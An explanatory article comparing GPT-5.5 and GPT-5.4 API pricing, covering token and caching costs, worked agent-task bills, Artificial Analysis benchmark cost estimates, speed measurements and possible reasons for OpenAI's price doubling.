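# GPT-5.5 API pricing and token efficiency compared with GPT-5.4

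## How API bills are calculated, and what GPT-5.4 cost in March 2026

GPT-5.5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in April 2026. Many people use such models in ChatGPT, either free or for a flat monthly fee. Developers who build a model into their own software use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI bills them for the amount of text sent in each direction. It charged twice as much per unit of text for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, its flagship model the month before, but said the new model would need fewer units to do the same work. Whether a customer's bill went up, and by how much, depended on what they used the model for.

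Two other companies supplied the best-known measurements. Artificial Analysis runs AI models through a fixed set of tests and publishes their speeds, costs and scores, including a composite score called the Intelligence Index. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models through a single API, so it has records of what customers paid for each model.

### Tokens and their prices

API prices are listed per million tokens. A token is a unit of text, either a word or part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Text in other languages can split into tokens quite differently.

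OpenAI charges separately for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text that the model processes from scratch. OpenAI charges less for cached input, which is text that its servers have recently processed and can reuse. Output is everything the model generates.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it that day in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* as slightly more expensive than the earlier GPT-5.2 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page listed prices of $2.50 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output. An output token cost six times as much as a fresh input token and sixty times as much as a cached one.

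Those are the standard rates. Customers who could wait for their results paid half price through the Batch and Flex services, and those who wanted priority processing paid double. If a request contained more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for the whole session. OpenAI charged 10 percent more to keep processing within a chosen region.

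### Reasoning tokens

Before and between the visible parts of an answer, the model generates reasoning tokens to work through the problem. The API hides these tokens, but OpenAI bills them at the output price. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a request may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The guide's sample usage record has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens and 162 are the visible answer, perhaps 120 words. At GPT-5.4's prices, the request would cost about 1.8 cents, including 1.5 cents for reasoning.

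Developers control how many reasoning tokens the model uses through a setting called reasoning effort, which in GPT-5.4 can be none, low, medium, high or xhigh. The setting is only a guide, and the model still uses fewer tokens on easy requests than on hard ones. The default is none for GPT-5.4 and medium for GPT-5.5, so a developer who had never changed the setting would have started paying for reasoning after switching to GPT-5.5.

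Developers can also cap the output. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the call ends without a visible answer, but OpenAI still charges for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Using all 25,000 would cost about 38 cents at GPT-5.4's price, and OpenAI doesn't charge for unused room.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, works through the bill for a single question with 500 fresh input tokens, 2,000 cached ones, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. At GPT-5.4's prices, the total is about 5.1 cents, 97 percent of it for output. The input price therefore hardly matters to a customer who mostly sends questions like that one, though it matters a great deal to a customer who runs agents.

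### Why agents pay for the same context repeatedly

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The developer's software carries it out and sends the result back in a new API call, and the model then chooses what to do next. Each call has to include the instructions, the definitions of the available tools, the files and results so far, and the model's earlier answers. The input therefore grows with each call, and by the tenth the customer has paid for the opening instructions ten times. Old reasoning is mostly left out, although OpenAI recommends sending it back during an unbroken run of tool calls.

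In systems with many tools, tool definitions can add thousands or even tens of thousands of tokens to every request, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. To reduce this, GPT-5.4 came with tool search, which gives the model a short list of tools and lets it look up a full definition only when it needs one. OpenAI tested this on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, Scale's tool-use benchmark, with 36 tool servers connected. Tool search used 47 percent fewer tokens than putting every definition in the context, with the same accuracy. Both runs used the same model, so the saving came from how OpenAI set up the requests. When token counts fall from one model to the next, changes in the surrounding software can likewise be a cause.

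Caching is the more effective remedy. As a model processes input, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them again to generate later tokens. OpenAI stores these results for the beginning of a request, and when another request begins with exactly the same text, its servers can load them instead of recomputing them. The match must be unbroken from the first token, so a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions prevents reuse of everything after it, as does replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. An agent that only adds to the end of its context is close to the ideal case. OpenAI mentions one such deployment, on its later models, in which more than 90 percent of input tokens came from the cache.

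OpenAI introduced the discount on cached input in October 2024, at 50 percent, for developers who repeatedly sent the same context, for instance while editing a codebase (*Prompt Caching in the API*, 2024). By autumn 2025 the discount was 90 percent, with no charge for storing the cached text (*Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers*, 2025). GPT-5.4 had the same terms.

### The cost of a task

The cost of a task is the sum, over all the calls it takes, of each token count times its price:

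cost per task = Σ over calls (fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Prices here are in dollars per million tokens, and the output count includes reasoning tokens.

In a hypothetical coding task, an agent makes five calls and uses 50,000 fresh input tokens, 150,000 cached input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The first call sends 30,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and code. Each later call repeats all the earlier input and adds 5,000 new tokens, which contain the model's last answer and the result of the last action. The model generates 2,000 tokens per call. If the cache works perfectly, GPT-5.4's prices give the following bill.

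| Call | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 2,000 | 5.125 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 5.375 |
| Total | 50,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 | 31.25 |

The task costs about $0.31. Fresh input accounts for 12.5 cents, cached input for 3.75 cents and output for 15 cents, so the two kinds of input together make up 52 percent of the bill. Without caching, the task would cost $0.65.

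The number of calls matters as much as the length of each one. If the agent needed ten calls and its context kept growing at the same rate, output would double but cached input would triple, to 450,000 tokens, because each later call resends a longer context. The bill would be $0.60 with caching and $1.61 without. A model that finishes in fewer steps therefore saves on input as well as output, even if its steps are no shorter.

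### Cost per token and cost per correct answer

Averaged over all 210,000 tokens, the $0.31 bill comes to about $1.49 per million, which is less than the list price of fresh input because most of the tokens were cached. Without caching, the average would be $3.10 at the same list prices, so the average cost per token depends heavily on the mix of tokens. It also doesn't show how many tokens a task took. If a model does a task with half the tokens in the same proportions, its cost per task halves but its cost per token stays the same.

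Cost per task is also limited because it counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. Cost per correct answer accounts for this by dividing total spending, including failed attempts, by the number of correct results.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, solving a small sudoku and transcribing distorted text. They ran each task 20 times per model through OpenRouter and calculated costs with the formula above, without the cached-input term. GPT-5.4 got 82.5 percent of the answers right. At an imaginary wage of 25 cents per correct answer, it would have earned $3.92 per 20 attempts after API costs. Those figures imply API costs of about 1.0 cent per attempt and 1.2 cents per correct answer.

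GPT-5 scored 21 percentage points lower on the same tasks. With that gap, GPT-5.4 could cost about a third more per attempt and still match GPT-5's cost per correct answer. This comparison counts only the cost of tokens. If someone has to find and fix mistakes, that work adds more to the cost of using the less accurate model.

### Flagship prices from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI raised its flagship prices twice before GPT-5.5. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from OpenAI's pages, including *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.2*. The last column shows what the example task would cost at those prices if every model used the same token counts, though in practice the counts would differ.

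| Model | API release | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | $1.25 | $0.125 | $10 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | $1.25 | $0.125 | $10 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | $0.31 |

OpenAI also lists a specialised coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at the same prices as GPT-5.2. OpenRouter's customers faced the same list prices as OpenAI's, since the input and output rates that Belotti and colleagues took from OpenRouter's API on 23 March 2026 match the table for all four models.

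OpenAI was making claims about token efficiency before GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.1, it left prices unchanged and said that the model used fewer tokens on easy requests. In its example, a question about a programming command took about 50 tokens, down from about 250 with GPT-5, so users with many such questions would pay less. OpenAI then raised prices by 40 percent with GPT-5.2, which Willison called "a rare increase". It justified the rise by saying that, on several agent tests, the model's efficiency still made it cheaper to reach a given level of quality. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI said only that greater efficiency "helps reduce the total number of tokens required for many tasks", and did not promise that bills would fall.

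The GPT-5.4 increase was also uneven, with both input prices rising 43 percent and the output price only 7 percent. With token counts unchanged, the single question from the developer forum would cost 8 percent more than on GPT-5.2, and the example coding task 23 percent more. To match GPT-5.2's cost on the coding task, GPT-5.4 would have to use 19 percent fewer tokens of every kind. If it saved only on output, it would need 39 percent fewer output tokens, because a shorter answer does not reduce the input half of the bill.

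GPT-5.4 stayed on sale at these rates after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In June 2026, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed both models, with every GPT-5.5 rate twice the corresponding GPT-5.4 rate.

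## April 2026: OpenAI doubles the price and keeps the speed per token

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. Most paying ChatGPT customers got it that day, as did users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. API customers had to wait because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), API access required different safeguards. On 24 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the API, along with GPT-5.5 Pro, a much more expensive version for hard problems, at the prices it had announced the day before.

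### The price list

The table compares the two models' prices in dollars per million tokens, in the order fresh input, cached input, output.

| Service | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 / $0.25 / $15 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | doubled |
| Standard, more than 272,000 input tokens | $5 / $0.50 / $22.50 | $10 / $1 / $45 | doubled |
| Batch and Flex | $1.25 / $0.125 / $7.50 | $2.50 / $0.25 / $15 | doubled |
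| Priority | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $12.50 / $1.25 / $75 | 2.5 times |
| Pro version | $30 / no discount / $180 | $30 / no discount / $180 | none |

The standard and Pro rates come from OpenAI's documentation, including *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.5 Pro*. The other rows use the multiples OpenAI announced. Apart from rounding, they match two pages by the third-party price tracker Tool Canopy, *OpenAI GPT-5.5 pricing* (2026) and *OpenAI GPT-5.4 pricing* (2026).

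Customers could avoid the increase by using Batch or Flex, which halved the price of GPT-5.5 to the standard per-token rate for GPT-5.4. Batch can take up to 24 hours to return results, while Flex responds more slowly and occasionally rejects requests when capacity runs out. Both suit overnight document processing, but not a chat assistant.

Prices rose most for customers who paid for speed. Priority, which OpenAI renamed Fast mode in July, generates tokens faster and more steadily than the standard service. OpenAI charged twice the standard rate for it with GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times with GPT-5.5. Because the standard rate also doubled, the Priority price rose 150 percent. With the same token counts, the five-call coding task that cost $0.31 on standard GPT-5.4 would cost $0.63 on GPT-5.4 with Priority and $1.56 on GPT-5.5 with Priority. OpenAI did not explain the higher multiple. In Codex, the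 corresponding fast mode for GPT-5.5 generated tokens 1.5 times as quickly as the standard mode, the same gain that OpenAI had advertised for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI kept the same terms for the surcharge on prompts of more than 272,000 input tokens, which applies to Standard, Batch and Flex. The higher rate covers the whole prompt, not just the part above the threshold. On GPT-5.5, a prompt of 270,000 fresh tokens costs $1.35, and one of 280,000 costs $2.80. An agent like the one in the coding example, which starts with 30,000 tokens and adds 5,000 per call, would exceed the threshold on its fiftieth call. OpenAI's *Priority Processing for API Customers* excluded long contexts on GPT-5.4, and Tool Canopy lists no long-context Priority rate for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also kept the 10 percent supplement for processing within a chosen region.

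*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model as GPT-5.5, except that it works through several lines of reasoning in parallel. Pro's price stayed the same while the standard model's doubled, so Pro went from twelve times the standard price to six times. OpenAI lists a long-prompt surcharge for GPT-5.4 Pro but not for GPT-5.5 Pro. It also raised Pro's default reasoning effort from medium to high, so a developer who kept the default could pay more even though the price per token was the same.

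### OpenAI's claims about token use

OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-5.5 used "significantly fewer tokens to complete the same Codex tasks". It also named three coding tests on which GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests multi-step command-line tasks, the score rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, it rose from 57.7 to 58.6 percent. On Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI test whose tasks would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours, it rose from 68.5 to 73.1 percent.

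OpenAI gave no overall percentage for the token savings and did not estimate how a typical customer's bill would change. Its announcement compared costs only with rival companies' coding models. The often-repeated figure of 40 percent fewer tokens came from Artificial Analysis. So did the net cost increase of about 20 percent, which The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) reported on 25 April. Some later guides, including *How much is GPT-5.5* from the API reseller CometAPI, attribute the 40 percent figure to OpenAI.

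The claims also didn't cover all uses of the API. OpenAI ran its tests at xhigh, the highest effort setting, but the API default is medium, and the token savings may be much smaller when the model reasons very little. OpenAI's promise about ordinary use applied only to Codex, its own software, where it said it had "carefully tuned the experience" so that most users would get better results with fewer tokens. A company that had built its own agent on the API got the new model without that tuning, and the tool-search test on GPT-5.4 had already shown how much an agent's software alone can change token counts.

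A lower token count can also mean that the model did less of the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before the release, and *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that its engineers were mostly impressed. But one engineer found the model too cautious about changing code, which saved tokens but made the results less correct, and came to treat the words "narrow fix" in its output as a signal to check the work again. Another engineer liked that Codex gathered a lot of context from the codebase and the internet before making a change. This may well produce better code, but it adds to the cost of input tokens.

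With every rate doubled, a customer's bill would stay level if the model used half as many tokens of every kind. Savings on output alone may not be enough. In the coding example, fresh and cached input together would cost 32.5 cents at GPT-5.5's prices, more than the 31.25 cents that the entire task cost on GPT-5.4, so the bill would be higher even if the model generated nothing. To break even, the agent would have to read less or finish in fewer calls. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 often needed "fewer retries", which would help, but it published no numbers. For the single question from OpenAI's developer forum, where output made up 97 percent of the bill, 52 percent fewer output tokens would be enough to break even.

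### How a larger model could run at the same speed

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 "matches GPT‑5.4 per-token latency in real-world serving", and presented this as an achievement because larger, more capable models are often slower to serve. To generate a token, the hardware reads the parts of the model it needs from memory and computes with them. A larger model generally requires more reading and computation per token.

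A provider can deliver a slower model's tokens to each customer faster by processing fewer requests at once on each machine. The machine then produces fewer tokens in total, so each one costs the provider more. So equal speed isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 cost OpenAI the same to run as GPT-5.4.

OpenAI attributed the speed to designing the model and the system that serves it together. It designed GPT-5.5 for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which link 72 graphics processors (GPUs) in a rack to work as one machine, and trained and served the model on them. It also improved the serving software, which used to split the requests on each GPU into a fixed number of chunks to spread the work across the GPU's cores. No fixed number suits every mixture of long and short requests, so Codex analysed several weeks of customer traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work to suit the incoming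 requests. OpenAI said this raised token generation speed by more than 20 percent. It did not publish the speeds before and after, so readers can't tell from this figure how much slower GPT-5.5 would otherwise have been.

### Why equal speed per token can still mean a shorter wait

Per-token latency is only part of what a user notices. When the model reasons before it answers, the user sees nothing until the first token of the visible answer arrives. Artificial Analysis calls this wait the time to first answer token. The total time for one request is roughly

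total time = time before generation starts + number of output tokens × per-token latency

where the output tokens include the hidden reasoning.

Suppose a model takes two seconds to start, then generates 8,000 reasoning tokens and a 2,000-token answer at 80 tokens per second. The answer begins after 102 seconds and ends after 127. If the model needed 40 percent fewer tokens of both kinds at the same speed, generation time would also fall 40 percent, from 125 seconds to 75, and the answer would begin after 62 seconds and end after 77. For an agent, total time would fall by a somewhat smaller percentage, because running tests or loading web pages between calls takes as long as before.

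### Speed measurements

Artificial Analysis regularly measures the speed of both models through OpenAI's API, but most of its early readings are available only through other sources. Shortly after GPT-5.4's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited its figure of 74 tokens per second in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. The first two rows of the table below come from comparison sites, Price Per Token's *GPT 5.4 API Pricing 2026* (2026) and *AI Model Comparison*, and neither gives the reasoning effort. The other rows are Artificial Analysis's own readings at xhigh effort, from *GPT-5.4 (Xhigh)*, *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)* and its later pages on the two models. Speeds are in tokens per second, and the wait is the time in seconds before the answer begins.

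| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.4 speed | GPT-5.4 wait | GPT-5.5 speed | GPT-5.5 wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 77 | 180 | | |
| June | 79 | 186 | 68 | 48 |
| 25 October | 96 | 118 | 86 | 39 |
| 17 November | | | 86 | 39 |
| 22 November | 74 | 80 | | |
| 24 November | 68 | 162 | | |

In the June and October readings that cover both models, GPT-5.5 was slower than GPT-5.4, by 14 and 11 percent. In November it was faster, by 16 percent against one GPT-5.4 reading and 26 percent against the other. The October and November speeds are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its definition of speed. By 22 November it was dividing output tokens by the total request time, including the initial wait, which it had previously counted separately.

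These readings broadly support OpenAI's claim. The gap between the models was small, and the faster model was not always the same one. GPT-5.4's speed also changed by 8 percent in two days. But there is no pair of readings from April. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis had marked both models as deprecated and was recommending successors, and the number of customers sharing the servers may have changed a lot since the launch.

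The difference in waiting time was much larger. In October, GPT-5.5 began its answer after 39 seconds and GPT-5.4 after 118. Almost all of that time was spent on reasoning, since each model started in about two seconds with reasoning switched off, according to the November readings in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* and its page on GPT-5.4. If the models generated hidden tokens as fast as visible ones, GPT-5.5 used roughly 3,200 reasoning tokens in October, about 70 percent fewer than the roughly 11,200 GPT-5.4 used. This estimate depends heavily on the day, and drops to about 45 percent with GPT-5.4's much shorter wait on 22 November.

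This is independent evidence that GPT-5.5 reasons more briefly at xhigh, although it comes from speed-test prompts rather than a range of real tasks. At low effort there was much less time to save, as GPT-5.5 began its answers after 2.3 seconds in November and GPT-5.4 after 3.3 seconds.

The effort setting affected the wait as much as the choice of model did. On GPT-5.5, lowering it from xhigh to high cut the wait from 39 seconds to 12.5, and the default, medium, cut it to 5.7. OpenAI's documentation rates GPT-5.4's speed as "Medium", and the June version rates GPT-5.5's as "Fast". The shorter waits would justify those labels better than the number of tokens per second does.

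### Why the price doubled

OpenAI justified the price only by saying that GPT-5.5 was "both more intelligent and much more token efficient". In March, it had said that GPT-5.4's higher price reflected "its improved capabilities". These are reasons for customers to accept the prices, but OpenAI did not disclose in either announcement what the models cost it to run. Explanations based on cost are therefore all inferences by outsiders.

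Kan and colleagues gave the most specific explanation. They identified GPT-5.5 as the first public model built on "Spud", OpenAI's codename for its newest pre-trained model. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They called Spud OpenAI's first real increase in the scale of pre-training since GPT-4.5. If that meant a larger model, each token would take more computation, which would explain a higher price per token. OpenAI's remark that larger models are slower to serve also suggests that GPT-5.5 is larger. However, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and more pre-training can also mean more text or more computing time for a model of similar size.

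The Pro price fits this explanation poorly. If each token had become twice as expensive to generate, Pro should have become more expensive too, because it runs the same model several times over. But OpenAI kept it at $30/$180. It may have reduced the number of parallel runs, accepted a lower margin on Pro, or already had a generous margin.

Computing capacity was also scarce. Kan and colleagues wrote of a "Great GPU Shortage", though they did not connect it to GPT-5.5's price. When a provider's machines are full, every request it accepts displaces another, so it can raise prices without losing business overall. The steeper Priority multiple makes sense in those conditions, because Priority customers pay to go ahead of others. But OpenAI did not change GPT-5.4's price. If its main aim had been to reduce the load on its machines, it would have had reason to raise that price too, unless it expected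 price-sensitive customers to stay on the older and possibly smaller model.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic and had less need to undercut it. Kan and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's flagship had historically been cheaper than Anthropic's. The new price put it slightly above Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. Engineers at SemiAnalysis had coded almost exclusively with Claude until GPT-5.5 came out, when most of them began switching between the two.

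A seller whose model uses fewer tokens has a reason to charge more for each one. Kan and colleagues argued that cost per task determines model prices. If a model does the same job with 40 percent fewer tokens, the provider earns 40 percent less per job at an unchanged price, and would have to raise the price by 67 percent to make up the difference. OpenAI raised it by 100 percent. By that arithmetic, about two-thirds of the increase would offset the saved tokens, and the rest would make each job more expensive. This explanation and the one based on competition both fit OpenAI's statements and the unchanged price of GPT-5.4, and neither requires knowing OpenAI's costs.

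### The claim that OpenAI's costs fell 35-fold

A more hostile explanation is that OpenAI's costs had fallen sharply and it kept the savings. *OpenAI Doubles the Price, Cuts Own Costs 35x* put this most bluntly, claiming that GB200 systems had cut OpenAI's serving cost per token about 35-fold and that OpenAI had passed none of the savings on to buyers.

The 35-fold figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. Its post about the GPT-5.5 launch said that the GB200 NVL72 "is capable of delivering 35x lower cost per million tokens" than the previous generation of systems. This describes what the hardware can do, and NVIDIA did not say that OpenAI's costs had fallen by that amount. TechRadar's *It was awesome to see it work* misreported the reduction as a comparison with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that NVIDIA's post never mentions.

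In an earlier post, NVIDIA had used the same number for different hardware, the newer GB300, which achieved "up to" 35 times lower cost per token than the older Hopper generation in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX tests. The maximum applied to services that have to respond quickly. For the GB200, NVIDIA cited a separate Signal65 analysis that put the cost per token at one-tenth of Hopper's. NVIDIA's software for the GB200 was improving by up to five times in four months on some workloads, so the GB200 may have come closer to 35 by April, but the launch post included no test results showing that it had.

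Even an accurate hardware figure would not show how much OpenAI's costs changed between the two models. The figure compares machines running the same model, but OpenAI changed the model and may have made it larger. The comparison also assumes a move from Hopper to the newer systems, and OpenAI has not said which machines served GPT-5.4. Newer hardware probably did reduce OpenAI's cost of running any given model. But outsiders do not know the cost per token of either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so they cannot calculate how much of the extra $15 per million output tokens was profit.

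## April 2026: the benchmark test that found 40 percent fewer tokens and 20 percent higher cost

OpenAI let Artificial Analysis test GPT-5.5 before the release, so independent cost figures appeared on the day of the announcement. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), running the Intelligence Index on GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort used about 40 percent fewer output tokens than on GPT-5.4 but cost about 20 percent more. Both percentages depend on the mix of tests in the index, so a customer's bill for other work can rise by much more or fall by half.

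### What Artificial Analysis measured

In April the Intelligence Index was a weighted average of ten evaluations, which OpenAI lists in its announcement. Artificial Analysis had recently replaced some older knowledge tests with harder business tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

Three of the ten evaluations run the model as an agent. Terminal-Bench Hard consists of command-line tasks, τ²-Bench Telecom simulates customer service for a phone company, and GDPval-AA covers office work from 44 occupations, which the model does with a command line and a web browser. At the time, an agent could take up to 100 turns on each GDPval-AA task. The other seven consist mostly of separate questions and cover scientific reasoning (GPQA Diamond and CritPt), scientific programming (SciCode), expert knowledge in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam), factual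 recall (AA-Omniscience), following instructions (IFBench) and reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR).

Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 at all five effort levels. GPT-5.5 scored 60 at xhigh, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4 at the same setting. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), published six days earlier, gives GPT-5.4's unrounded score as 56.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1 point, so a gain of 3 points is unlikely to be noise.

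GPT-5.4 generated 121 million output tokens in its run. The image descriptions in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) give two different figures for GPT-5.5. A bar chart shows 75 million, which would be 38 percent fewer than GPT-5.4, and a scatter plot shows about 68 million, which would be 44 percent fewer. The bar chart is probably right, because 38 percent is closer to the published "~40%" and the scatter-plot figure is only an approximate reading of a point's position.

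Artificial Analysis did not publish dollar totals for the two xhigh runs, but readers can estimate them from its comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 cost about $4,800 at its highest setting, and GPT-5.5 cost 30 percent less, or about $3,360. Since GPT-5.5 cost 20 percent more than GPT-5.4, the GPT-5.4 run cost about $2,800.

DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that a run in March cost $2,950, which provides a check on the estimate. The article labels the model GPT-5.4 Pro, but that must be a mistake, since $2,950 would buy only 16 million output tokens at Pro's price. The total differs from the estimate by $150, less than the difference between the two totals Artificial Analysis reported for Opus 4.7, $4,406 on 17 April and $4,800 on 23 April. Comparing totals from different dates can therefore introduce an error of almost 10 percent, about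 half the size of the 20 percent cost increase.

### From 40 percent fewer tokens to 20 percent more cost

The chart caption from Artificial Analysis refers to a 40 percent reduction in output tokens only. The usual explanation of the higher cost applies that reduction to all tokens. Each token costs twice as much and the model uses 0.6 times as many, so the bill is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the old one. The Decoder explained the result this way on 24 April, writing that the model "uses about 40 percent fewer tokens". This calculation is correct for a whole bill only if input tokens also fall by 40 percent.

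A more general formula treats the two separately. Let s be the share of the old bill that went on input, a the new amount of input divided by the old, and b the same ratio for output. If R is the new bill divided by the old one, then

R = 2 × [s·a + (1 − s)·b]

The 2 is there because OpenAI doubled every standard rate. Using one ratio for both fresh and cached input is a simplification, because the two can change by different amounts.

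If output falls by 40 percent and input stays the same, a is 1 and b is 0.6, and the formula reduces to

R = 1.2 + 0.8s

The increase is then smallest, at 20 percent, for a customer who pays almost entirely for output. For the single question from OpenAI's developer forum, input made up 3.4 percent of the bill, so the increase would be 23 percent. A customer who sends long documents and gets back one-word answers would pay almost double.

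The five-call coding task is in between, because input made up 52 percent of its $0.31 bill on GPT-5.4. The table shows what the task would cost on GPT-5.5 under different assumptions about token use.

| Token use on GPT-5.5 | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost | Change from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-5.4 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 | $0.625 | +100% |
| 40 percent less output | 50,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 | $0.505 | +62% |
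| Three calls instead of five | 40,000 | 65,000 | 6,000 | $0.4125 | +32% |
| 40 percent less of everything | 30,000 | 90,000 | 6,000 | $0.375 | +20% |

The three-call case shows the most realistic way for an agent to reduce both input and output. Output falls by 40 percent because the model makes two fewer calls of the same length. Cached input falls by 57 percent, but fresh input falls by only 20 percent because the agent must still send the 30,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and code at the start.

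If output fell by 40 percent on the coding task, the customer would break even only if spending on input, measured at the old prices, fell by 59 percent. An agent could do this by reading fewer files, but finishing in three calls would not be enough.

### Did the number of input tokens fall too?

Artificial Analysis did not report input tokens in April, but they can be estimated from its other numbers. At GPT-5.4's price, 121 million output tokens cost $1,815. That leaves about $985 of the estimated $2,800 for input, enough for 394 million tokens. On GPT-5.5, 75 million output tokens cost $2,250, which leaves $1,110 of the $3,360 for input, enough for 222 million tokens. By this estimate, input fell by about 44 percent, slightly more than output did.

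The calculation uses the full input price because the cost totals did not yet include discounts for cached input. Artificial Analysis said this on 17 April and added that it would include the discounts "in the near future".

The exact percentage by which input tokens fell is uncertain because it is calculated from rounded numbers. If the true cost increase was between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, input fell by between 40 and 47 percent. If GPT-5.5 used 68 million output tokens instead of 75 million, input fell by about 33 percent. It is much more certain that input fell at all, because if GPT-5.5 had used the same 394 million input tokens, its run would have cost about $4,220, an increase of 51 percent rather than about 20 percent.

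The saving probably came from the three agent tests. In the other seven, most of the input is question text, which is the same for both models unless they split it into tokens differently. In an agent test, the input depends on how many calls the model makes and how much it reads. GPT-5.5 probably finished these tasks in fewer calls or read less text. Since input on the other seven tests could hardly fall, input on the agent tests must have fallen by more than 44 percent.

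A developer whose agent saves the same share of tokens as in the test could still see costs rise by more than 20 percent, because Artificial Analysis priced all input at the full rate. An agent that keeps its context in order is charged a tenth of that rate for most of its input. The later calls in a run consist mostly of this cached input, so skipping them saves much less than it would at the full rate. In the coding example, going from five calls to three would raise the bill by only 8 percent, from 65 cents to 70.5, if all input were charged at the full rate. With a working cache, the same change raises it by 32 percent. OpenRouter's billing records later showed increases of 49 to 92 percent, although they measured cost per million tokens instead of cost per task.

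On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began counting cached input and replaced or upgraded several of the tests. GPT-5.5 at xhigh then scored 55 and cost $0.99 per task. The score is lower because the tests are harder, and neither number can be compared with the April results.

### Effort levels and their cost

The 20 percent increase applies to a customer who used GPT-5.4 at xhigh and kept that setting after switching to GPT-5.5. The table shows GPT-5.5's results at each effort level. The scores for levels below xhigh are from Artificial Analysis, as republished in Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (medium)* (2026) and its companion pages *GPT-5.5 (low)*, *GPT-5.5 (high)* and *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)*. The costs at low and medium are Artificial Analysis's own figures, and those at xhigh are the estimates above.

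| Model and effort | Index score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56.8 | about $2,800 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | about $3,360 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 56.7 | about $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 50.8 | about $500 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 40.9 | |

At medium effort, GPT-5.5 scored the same as GPT-5.4 had at xhigh, for about 57 percent less money. A customer satisfied with GPT-5.4's results at xhigh could save that much by switching models and lowering the effort by two steps. Since GPT-5.5's price per token is double, its medium run must have used about 79 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.4's xhigh run, weighting each kind of token by its price.

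Some of that saving may come from the lower effort setting rather than the new model. GPT-5.4 would also have been cheaper at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis published no total for it at that setting. The comparison shows that GPT-5.5 could match GPT-5.4's best result for much less, but not which model was the better value for someone already using GPT-5.4 at a lower effort.

Higher settings bring diminishing returns. Going from low to medium added 5.9 points for about $700, or about $120 per point. Going from medium to xhigh added 3.3 points for about $2,160, or about $650 per point. Whether those last points are worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be. They may well be worth it for a bank checking contracts, but probably not for a shop sorting customer emails.

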